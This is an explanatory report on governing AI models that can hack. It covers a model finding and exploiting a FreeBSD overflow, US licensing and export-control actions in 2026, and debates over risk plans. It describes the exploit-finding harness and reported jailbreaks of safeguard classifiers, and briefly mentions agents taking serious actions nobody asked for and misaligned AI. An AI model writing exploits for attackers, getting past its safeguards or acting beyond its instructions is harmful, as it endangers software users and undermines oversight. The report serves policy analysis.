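# Governing AI models that can hack: restricting particular models or requiring transparent risk plans

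## Cyber-capable AI models and the two approaches to governing them

A cyber-capable model is a general-purpose AI model that can find flaws in software and turn them into working attacks with little human help. Security researchers call such a flaw a vulnerability, the code that takes advantage of it an exploit, and the change that removes it a patch. These models became an urgent concern for governments in April 2026, when the AI developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to offer the model to the general public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

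Officials, developers and security researchers have since argued over two ways of governing such models. A government can restrict a particular model by deciding who may use it or by holding back its release. Or it can require every large developer to publish and follow a plan for managing severe risks across all its models. Both approaches must account for the fact that these models can do the same work for attackers and defenders.

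### One flaw, from discovery to patch

FreeBSD is a free operating system, often used on servers. In 2008 its developers added code that checks signatures on requests to a file server, and it contained a mistake that remained for 17 years. The code copied part of each incoming message into a fixed-size space in memory with 96 bytes of room left, but the only length check allowed up to 400 bytes. A sender could therefore write up to 304 bytes of their own choosing past the end of the space, over the data that determines what the processor runs next.

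*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model found the vulnerability. The researchers put the source code in a container cut off from the internet and let the model read the code, run it and test its guesses. The software around a model that supplies tools, memory and repeated attempts is called a harness, and theirs was simple. The model ranked the files from 1 to 5 by how likely each was to hold an interesting bug. Separate copies of the model then worked through the files ranked most likely, and a final copy judged whether the resulting reports were real and worth attention. The instruction amounted to one line asking the model to find a security vulnerability in the program.

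For FreeBSD, Carlini and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt asking for exploits, so that they could submit the most severe bugs first. After several hours and hundreds of files, the model returned an attack that gives a stranger full control of the server. The attack needed more than 1,000 bytes of instructions but had room for only 200, so the model split it across six messages, five to put the pieces in memory and one to run them. The researchers say nobody helped the model between the request and the finished exploit.

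People handled the remaining steps. Nicholas Carlini checked the bug himself and reported it on 19 March 2026, according to the timeline in *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN · freebsd/freebsd-src*, Anthropic's record of the disclosure. A FreeBSD developer, markj, added a check that the copied data will fit (*rpcsec_gss*, 2026). The FreeBSD Project released the patch with *FreeBSD Security Advisory FreeBSD-SA-26:08.rpcsec_gss* (2026) on 26 March, a week after the report. The attack on the operating system works only where the owner has loaded one non-standard module, so not every FreeBSD server was at risk. The advisory is inconsistent about whether the attacker must first log in, but according to both markj's note and Anthropic's report, this isn't necessary.

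A flaw remains dangerous after it is patched, because anyone can locate it by comparing the old code with the new, and many owners are slow to update their systems. Carlini and colleagues gave the model 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. It picked 40 that looked usable, and more than half of its attempts to write exploits for those succeeded. Owners used to have some time to update while attackers worked out an exploit by hand, but a model that can write one in hours takes much of that time away.

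Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills, and the jump in 2026 was mostly in exploitation. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous model, turned known bugs in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times when the researchers repeated the experiment. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic was most worried that Mythos Preview could also combine partial attacks into complete ones.

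Anthropic published these figures about its own model, and outsiders could inspect very few of the potential flaws because software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of them at the time. Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute provide some independent support. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, by the law firm CMS, reports that in these tests Mythos was the only model ever to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Mythos averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

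### Why the same request serves both sides

The researchers asked for a FreeBSD exploit for a defensive reason, although a criminal could send the same one-sentence request and receive the same program. From the source code alone, they might have concluded that a standard protection against this kind of overflow would stop any attack. Only the attempt to build an exploit showed that the protection was missing at this spot, which made the bug far more urgent to fix.

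People in the field call this dual use. Anthropic concedes that, with its later models, queries that help a security professional could be dangerous coming from someone malicious. The danger depends on who is asking and what they do with the answer, and the wording of a request is poor evidence of either.

No natural line separates cyber-capable models from ordinary ones. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, says that existing models are capable enough to be useful to attackers. Somebody therefore has to choose the threshold for any rule on "dangerous" models.

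### What a government order can reach

A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. Anthropic keeps the weights of its models to itself and sells hosted access, so customers send requests over a network and get back answers. Every request passes through systems that Anthropic controls, where it can use filters, refusals and account checks as safeguards.

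In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, for the general public, came with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse and pass suspect requests to a weaker model. According to Anthropic, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Mythos 5, for a small group of defenders, came with the cyber safeguards lifted. An order that names "the model" may therefore cover two products with very different risks.

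A model's safeguards can fail against jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting the model that get past them. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours of testing, though the UK institute made progress towards one in a brief trial. The company thinks preventing jailbreaks completely is probably impossible and aims to make them slow and costly. People can also disagree about what a successful jailbreak made the model do. After US officials acted on a reported bypass of Fable 5 in June, a group of security leaders wrote a letter, covered by SC Media, saying that the method had produced only secure code review, which they did not consider an offensive capability.

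Hosted access is the easiest thing for a government to control, because it can order the company to switch off the service. But a restriction aimed at some users can cut off others too. When the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality on the spot, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

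An open-weight model is different because its developer publishes the weights. Anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines and leave out the developer's safeguards. A government can try to forbid publication beforehand, and it can prosecute people who misuse a copy, but it cannot recall the copies by giving the developer an order. *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion piece in Transformer, objects to export controls in general for the same reason, that such a control "only works on something that lives in one place".

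Harnesses and human skill are even harder to restrict. Any competent programmer can write a harness, and Carlini and colleagues mention that an outside security company got the older Opus 4.6 to exploit the same FreeBSD flaw with a person guiding it. Both contribute to how dangerous a model is, and an order about the model doesn't restrict either.

### Three questions that separate the approaches

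The two approaches differ in what triggers the rule, what it demands and when it acts.

A model-specific restriction is a government order or licence condition that limits who may use a named model or class of models by requiring permission. It does the most good before release, though a government can also impose one afterwards. The June order was one such restriction. It covered two models, and customers kept access to all the others, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

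A company-wide risk plan is a developer's published account of how it tests for, limits and reports severe risks across all its models. Some writers call this approach entity-based regulation because the company triggers the requirements. The developer must publish the plan and follow it, both before a release and for as long as the company operates.

Actual policies fit these definitions to varying degrees, and licensing fits the first one best. The Office of Rep. Liccardo, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), described the June action as a licence requirement on the public distribution of a frontier model (one of the most advanced available).

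Pre-release review is looser and entirely voluntary. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June and the Federal Register printed as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells officials to set a classified test of cyber capability. The director of the National Security Agency determines whether a model passes the threshold, which makes it a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. Trusted partners are organisations allowed to use a restricted model early, or instead of the public. The order says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence.

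Either a developer or a government can stage access to a model. Anthropic began in April by giving access to its launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. By 6 October, security teams could apply to its three-tier access programme. The government also staged access when it first eased the June order. Fortune (2026) reported that Mythos 5 could return to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers while Fable 5 remained unavailable.

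California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is the main American example of a law requiring published risk plans. According to CMS, large developers must assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. The act does not explicitly forbid the release of a dangerous model, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

| Policy | Trigger | Demand | Timing | Example |
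|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | A named model or class of models | Government permission | Before release, or after it by cutting off access | US export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Pre-release review | A model above a capability threshold | Access for government testers; permission only if the law adds it | Before release | Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) |
| Staged access | A model that the developer or government considers risky | Users must qualify as trusted | From first release, widening later | Project Glasswing |
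| Published risk plans | A large developer | Disclosure, and keeping to the plan | Before release and continuously | California's act |

The middle rows combine features of both approaches. The executive order focuses on particular models, as a restriction would, but asks for private disclosure to the government and leaves the decision to release with the company. European rules rely on a company's own process but attach a condition to release. CMS explains that signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must complete a full risk assessment two weeks before they put a model on the European market, and may go ahead only if the risk is acceptable.

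### Two meanings of "plan"

The word "plan" causes confusion in this debate because people use it for both government actions and company documents.

The experts WIRED quoted in June 2026 wanted governments to develop broader and more transparent plans of their own. The open letter against the Fable 5 order had a similar aim. According to Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model* (2026), the letter recommended that regulators consult industry and academia, make rules through a democratic process, enforce them openly with time to fix problems, and restrict no more than safety requires. These proposals all concern how officials act and would not require developers to publish anything.

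A government's plan can also consist of public work on defence. Schneier's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026) calls for an AI "public option" and for funding of open-source models and harnesses that balance capability with safety. The executive order also includes a defence programme, with a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches, and help for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get better tools. In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a letter asking for a global effort to strengthen cyber defences (Crellin, 2026, *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*).

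Transparency laws such as California's put the duty of transparency on companies. A person can support such a law and also want a better government plan, but support for one is weak evidence of support for the other. For example, a security expert's objection that the June order was sudden and unexplained is not an endorsement of California's law.

### Combining them, and where people disagree

A government could use both approaches, requiring risk plans from every large developer and keeping the power to stop a particular release when testing reveals a danger. Anthropic called the June shutdown a misunderstanding but said it did not oppose the government having the power to block unsafe releases, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*. Deciding how much to rely on each approach is harder and depends on several disagreements.

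One is about the capability lag, the time between one developer reaching a capability and another developer, or an open-weight model, matching it. If the lag is long, restricting one model can give defenders useful time to patch. If it is only a few months, the restriction soon holds back that company's customers but few attackers. CMS noted fears in the spring that open-weight models might come close to Mythos within six months.

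People also disagree about what a regulator can verify, and outsiders have trouble checking the information that either approach requires. Officials need to know what a model can do and whether its safeguards work before they can restrict it sensibly. If they rely on a company's plan instead, they need to know whether the company's tests are reliable and whether staff follow the plan when a launch date is close.

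Keeping a model from the public denies it to criminals, but also to maintainers of small open-source projects who could have used it to find bugs before attackers do. The signatories of the June letter said that the order had taken the best models away from defenders. Staged access eases this problem for organisations chosen as trusted partners, so the choice of partners matters a good deal.

The last question is who may decide. Before the executive order, Elly Rostoum wrote for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) that Anthropic was in practice behaving like a regulator, because it set the terms of access and disclosure for a tool that government agencies had begun to use. A government needs legal authority to take over those decisions, and critics of the June order doubted that export controls, which were written for goods, provide that authority over software that customers access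 on a company's own computers.

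## What the US government did in 2026

The government began with an informal objection from the White House to Anthropic's plan to expand access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had shared the model with about 50 organisations and planned to add another 70. According to the article *US to evaluate upcoming models*, officials cited national security and questioned whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing Mythos users and the government. Anthropic did not say whether it would challenge the administration's authority to limit distribution.

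By August the administration had set up a voluntary testing scheme, put export controls on two Anthropic models and persuaded OpenAI to delay the full launch of one of its own. The government has published the executive order behind the scheme but not the scheme's detailed rules or the export-control letter, so most accounts of these come from the companies or from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

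### From a cancelled draft to Executive Order 14409

Around the end of April, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director held two meetings about models like Mythos Preview, one with technology and security companies and one with trade groups. Two unnamed sources described the meetings in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Officials disagreed about what to do next. Some wanted the government to get new models first, without the power to block their release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), which cites the Times. The cyber office was also working on a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them. A White House official dismissed talk of executive orders as speculation.

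The Commerce Department acted more openly. On 5 May it announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its standards institute already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Later that month, officials prepared an executive order. Nextgov's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cites several people familiar with the draft, who said it would set up a voluntary framework for developers to share information before releasing a model. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and much of the government's cyber work, might run classified tests. But the White House pulled the draft on 21 May. The website Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) instead describes the cancelled version as a mandatory 90-day review. Nextgov's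 account is probably more accurate because it came from people who knew the plan, but only the text of the draft could confirm which is right.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up the process and described how it should work.

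Officials first write the classified hacking test and set its threshold. They share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company may not learn how close its model came to the threshold.

The NSA director consults the National Cyber Director, the head of CISA and the president's science adviser before deciding whether a model is covered. A developer can ask for this decision while still building the model, but has no right to opt out of being judged. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, the head of the Abundance Institute, complaining that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can’t see or contest". He is right about the label, but the order attaches no duty or penalty to it, so under the order the developer of a covered model can refuse to hand it over and release it anyway.

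A developer that takes part can give the government access to its model for up to 30 days. In return, the developer gets terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, so the public could wait longer than 30 days if those partners also get access first. *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) instead describes the 30 days as coming before public release.

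The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, with the stated aims of promoting secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure. The order has no criteria for choosing between, say, a large bank and a small software project, and no procedure for when the developer and the government disagree.

The administration's defenders can point to section 3(c), under which nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence or other permission for developing or releasing a model. Officials therefore can't use section 3 as their authority for a licence, but section 5 preserves any powers that other laws give their agencies. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) overstates section 3(c) by calling it an explicit prohibition on mandatory licensing. According to an analysis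 in Just Security, the president could not lawfully have created a licensing scheme with this order anyway without a statute to support it.

The Congressional Research Service pointed out in July that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if big developers decline to join or the review is too short to find the risks. It also warned that hackers might target federal systems holding sensitive details about many models.

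The NSA decides which models are dangerous, but it also wants early access to models for its own use. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, on making the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff. "We want access to all the models," the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August. Defense One cites a New York Times report, based on current and former officials, that the NSA was using Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

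Meanwhile the public began to see less of the government's testing. Officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department unit that tests models, to pause its public reports while the order took effect, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal story relayed by Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd wrote a letter about the reported instruction (Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026)). The evidence is stronger for the pause than for the instruction, because the Associated Press also reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, in a story carried in Spanish as N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*.

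### The June directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Hoefer notes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026) that the department's letter is not public and that most of what people know about it is second-hand. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department sent the letter.

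CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) makes clear that the government did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic shut everyone out because it could not check nationality. Blocking other countries would not have been enough, because the ban also applied to foreigners living in the United States. Other developers may now need to consider checking nationality, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide to the directive, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

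The reason for the directive is still in dispute. Anthropic said it had received no specific details of the security concern, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). In a statement quoted in NTD's *Anthropic Abruptly Disables 2 Claude Models*, the company said it understood that the government believed it had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. Anthropic replied that it didn't rely on its filters alone but also monitored the model's use to detect and shut down attacks, according to Padmanabhan (2026), in *US tells Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, Mythos 5 access*.

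According to Hoefer, another company reported jailbreaking Mythos and the result alarmed officials, so the accounts differ even on which product was at issue. Anthropic said that other models already on the market could produce the same behaviour. A security researcher who had seen the underlying work called it defensive research and rejected the word "jailbreak". The security leaders who signed the June open letter also doubted that the work showed an offensive capability.

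According to some reporting, officials instead feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and could reverse-engineer it or use its answers to train a rival model. Hoefer warns that this account has a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the issue.

These explanations call for different remedies. A jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, so the natural response is to fix the safeguards. If a foreign group has gained access, it makes more sense to control who can use the model. The directive's focus on nationality is only weak evidence for the China explanation. Export controls apply to foreigners in any case, so officials may have focused on nationality only because that was the legal power they had available.

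The government eased the directive two weeks later. In a letter dated 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had worked with officials on the risks and that "appropriate safeguards" now allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. The letter did not permit use of Fable 5, according to a CNN story carried by Egypt Independent, *US government allows Anthropic limited release of AI model* (2026). Over 100 companies and institutions, many of them in the Fortune 500, would get access, according to one unnamed source in a Reuters report carried by the South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026).

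Mythos 5 had no cyber safeguards, but the government could decide who used it. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its cyber safeguards depended on filters that the reported jailbreak had called into question.

The directive also affected government staff. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the dispute, according to Defense One.

Talks about Fable 5 continued into the weekend after Lutnick's letter. Fable 5 was also available again by 4 August, when Forlini wrote about the episode. She says the government worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the two models returned. Defense One reported later that month that the administration had lifted the restrictions.

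### OpenAI's delayed launch

On the day of Lutnick's letter, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but held back the full public launch. Government officials had seen its plans and what the models could do, and had asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, reports both statements.

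It's less clear how much say the government had over the partners. OpenAI said only that it had told the government who was participating. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the partners as "vetted by the federal government", and PYMNTS reported that the administration had approved them. OpenAI would have conceded much more by letting officials choose the partners than by telling them who the partners were.

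The delay lasted about two weeks. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. GPT-5.6 came out the next day. OpenAI had cooperated, but it said it did not think this kind of government access process should become the long-term default.

Google seems to have had an easier time. On 21 July it said that officials had received its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before the public did, and Forlini mentions no request to delay or limit the launch.

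### The framework that stayed private

The executive order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August a White House official said it was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials held meetings in Washington to explain the framework to companies. Forlini's sources said that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and several smaller companies attended.

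The order classifies the hacking test, which gave officials a reason to keep it secret, but it does not classify the framework. The White House official said the administration was not going to "broadcast" details to everyone merely because they were unclassified.

Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), which cites unnamed people who heard about the meetings. Their account includes some details that are not in the order and differs from it in places.

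| Question | Public text of the order | Framework, according to Axios' unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Which models count? | Models that pass a classified threshold for cyber capability | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, with no clear definition of either |
| Who reviews them? | The NSA director decides whether a model is covered, after consulting other officials | Officials from several parts of the administration |
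| What do developers hand over? | Access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model | A version as close as possible to the one they plan to release |
| How do officials protect the model? | Terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk | High-security storage, limits on employees' access and detailed logs |
| Who are the trusted partners? | Organisations that the developer and government choose together | Still unclear, including whether foreign governments qualify |
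| What about open-weight models? | No exemption | Outside the framework, with no restrictions on models already released |

The exemption for open-weight models matters most. Nobody can recall published weights, so a check before release would be more useful for open-weight models than for hosted ones. Officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, 2026). Even then, a voluntary scheme would have little influence over Chinese developers, who publish some of the strongest open-weight models. Hoefer told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for these developers (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

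Several people objected to the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling", Forlini reports. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, said that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports that industry figures also worried that firms that had not attended the briefings might stay out of a voluntary review because they knew too little about it.

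Secrecy also favours the companies that officials invited to preview the framework. They could start preparing their next models for review in August, while others had to guess at the rules. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked the White House to publish the framework.

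The framework was still private on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed basic points that remained unsettled, including which models it covers. Three days later, the NSA, CISA and the Commerce Department's standards institute published ten voluntary practices for AI developers on handling incidents, separate from the framework. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that these practices deal with AI agents that take serious actions nobody told them to take. By early December, there was no sign that the White House had released the framework.

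It is also unclear whether companies are using it. Kosiba would not name the developers in talks with the NSA or say whether any had provided an unreleased model, and Defense One noted that his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully running. The flagship models that came after the August meeting, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, may have been shown to the government under the framework, under the older testing agreements with the Commerce Department, or not at all.

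### Is this licensing in practice?

Critics with very different politics have said that the administration built a licensing system while denying it. The earliest were on the right. When Trump signed the order, a writer at the Foundation for American Innovation argued that its voluntary tests would become mandatory approval. On 26 June the same writer said that the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had proved this right (*What Should Be Done*, 2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, told Semafor that officials were concocting a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under President Biden. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico, according to PYMNTS, that it was an "almost vibes-based system".

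The Center for American Progress makes the fullest argument that these steps together amount to a licensing regime, though it concedes that no single step created one. It says the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Companies know what happened to Anthropic in June, so they may feel pressure to comply with requests described as "voluntary".

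The Center for American Progress also worries about favouritism. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax limits on some military uses of its models. If officials can approve releases in secret, they could hold back one company's model and approve a rival's, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether security was the real reason. The think tank describes this as a risk, and accepts that the June action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

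The word "licensing" fits some of these cases better than others. It is close to literal for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, since the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement and then eased it for users it had approved. GPT-5.6 is harder to classify. No public order told OpenAI to wait, and the company described the limited launch as a response to a request. But that request came two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's best models off the market, so refusing would have been risky. Google's early sharing of 3.5 Flash Cyber looks much more like ordinary cooperation. All of this happened before the framework was finished, and the secrecy since then makes it hard to know whether the pattern has continued.

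The administration responds that the process is voluntary. Section 3(c) supports this as far as the order itself goes, and Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* notes that the White House has made opposition to AI regulation a central part of its agenda. In September the White House and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits, which is further evidence against the idea that officials were building a permanent licensing system. Trump described the accord as "self-policing", and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a move in the opposite direction from the June order. But the accord doesn't remove the export-control powers that the Commerce Department claimed in June, and developers planning releases still have no published standard for when officials might use them again.

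## The case for restricting particular models

When a developer releases a cyber-capable model, the developer earns revenue and its customers get a useful tool, but an attack using the model can harm a hospital or a water company that has never dealt with either. Supporters of restriction therefore argue that the developer should not decide alone whether to release it. *After Mythos*, an essay from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), draws this conclusion for any model with dangerous capabilities.

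Harm to outsiders justifies some kind of public rule, but it could equally justify a rule requiring developers to pay for damage or publish risk plans. The case for stopping a particular model therefore needs more premises.

### From harm to outsiders to a power to refuse

Once a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, nobody can take them back, whereas delaying a safe model by a month deprives its users of it only for that month. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, want developers to release frontier models only when the government can assure the public that they are safe, whether the developer publishes the weights or sells hosted access.

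This premise is much weaker for hosted access. On 12 June, users lost Fable 5 within about five hours of the government's letter, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Rivals can still copy some of a hosted model's ability by training their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. ARI cites reports of massive distillation campaigns by Chinese developers. Even so, the June order applied to the kind of release that is easiest to undo, while the framework that followed exempted open-weight models.

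Supporters also expect competition to push developers into releasing models too early. ARI cites OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which reached the "high" risk level for cybersecurity under the company's own rules. Critics allege that OpenAI released it without some of the safeguards this rating required. Similarly, a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic was "overly confident" about Fable 5.

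The record is more mixed than these examples suggest. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from public release in April, though no law required it to. ARI replies that little would compel the next developer to do the same. The government also helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to a person close to Anthropic quoted by Reuters in iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. If so, officials missed the same problem as the company, and a licensing agency with the same evidence might well have granted a licence.

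A short delay could let defenders patch important software before attackers get the model. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an administration official said that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. This works only if defenders keep the model while everyone else waits. In June, Anthropic cut off the defenders using Mythos 5 along with the public, so the order held up some of their defensive work for two weeks. A delay is also less useful the sooner rivals catch up.

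A developer can publish a careful risk plan, follow every step, decide that the remaining risk is acceptable, and still release a model that outsiders consider dangerous. ARI adds that these plans can be worded ambiguously enough to let a company put the launch first. This objection is weaker if the law lets an outside body overrule the company's conclusion, but such a law is close to licensing.

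Harm to outsiders and competitive pressure justify mandatory risk plans about as well as they justify restrictions on particular models. Better reasons to check a particular model before release are that published weights can't be recalled and that a delay gives defenders time to patch vulnerabilities. These reasons are strongest for open-weight models and for restrictions that don't limit defenders' access.

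### What the supporters want

Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, wanted a general system for approving new models. On 6 May he said the administration was studying an order under which they would be released "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", as Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reports. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve new medicines before companies can sell them. The technology industry and other parts of the White House resisted Hassett's idea, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) reports that by July the outgoing White House AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, was ruling out formal licensing.

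The officials who defended the June order mostly pointed to Anthropic's behaviour. One blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to concerns, in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). Another told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", a remark that the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* repeats. A source close to Anthropic said that officials, when they first called, asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. All three spoke anonymously and had a side in the dispute.

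Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave another reason in the letter, which Reuters saw. He warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get the models. The warning makes the China explanation for the order more credible than a single press report did, though Lutnick may have worded it partly to fit the export-control rules he was using.

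One official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the administration, but officials have not published such a rule.

ARI wants developers to argue for a model's safety before release and independent evaluators to check the argument. Mark and Scher analyse approval regulation, under which a company needs a government licence, and apply it to training as well as release. They wrote seven months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Their main worry is misaligned AI, which pursues aims its makers did not intend. They call approval regulation a sound policy but do not specifically endorse making it a priority.

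The Ban Superintelligence Act, a bill backed by Senator Bernie Sanders, would go furthest. Developers would need a permit from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to work on "advanced" AI, and the department could keep changing the definition of "advanced", according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic accepts a much narrower power to block releases, through a process set by statute.

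### A licence from start to finish

The Atlantic Council points out that the United States has no clear, public process for restricting a privately developed model. But the proposals and the events of June provide most of what such a process would need. Suppose a developer plans to sell hosted access to a new model.

A developer first has to find out whether it needs a licence. A law could set the threshold by performance on a fixed exploit test. Anthropic's Firefox test, for example, would have easily separated Mythos Preview from Opus 4.6. A classified test like the government's is harder to game, but developers wouldn't know whether their models met the threshold, so a mandatory scheme would need at least a public rule of thumb for when to apply for a licence.

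The developer then submits its evidence, including test results (failures too) and a release plan describing who will get the model and with what safeguards. It also hands over a version of the model very close to the one it wants to sell.

Independent testers test that version with the safeguards on, to see whether they withstand attacks, and with the safeguards off, to see how much harm the model could do if they fail. Testers should use the best harness they can build, because attackers will too. ARI notes that there may not yet be enough qualified outside evaluators for this work.

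The agency decides by a deadline and gives written reasons. The cancelled draft of Executive Order 14409 would have given officials up to 90 days with a model, three times as long as the final order allows, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The law also has to specify whether a model is refused or approved if the agency misses its deadline. Automatic refusal would let officials block a model by doing nothing, while automatic approval would mean that an understaffed agency lets models through unexamined. Mark and Scher expect slow administrative procedure to be the largest obstacle to approval regulation.

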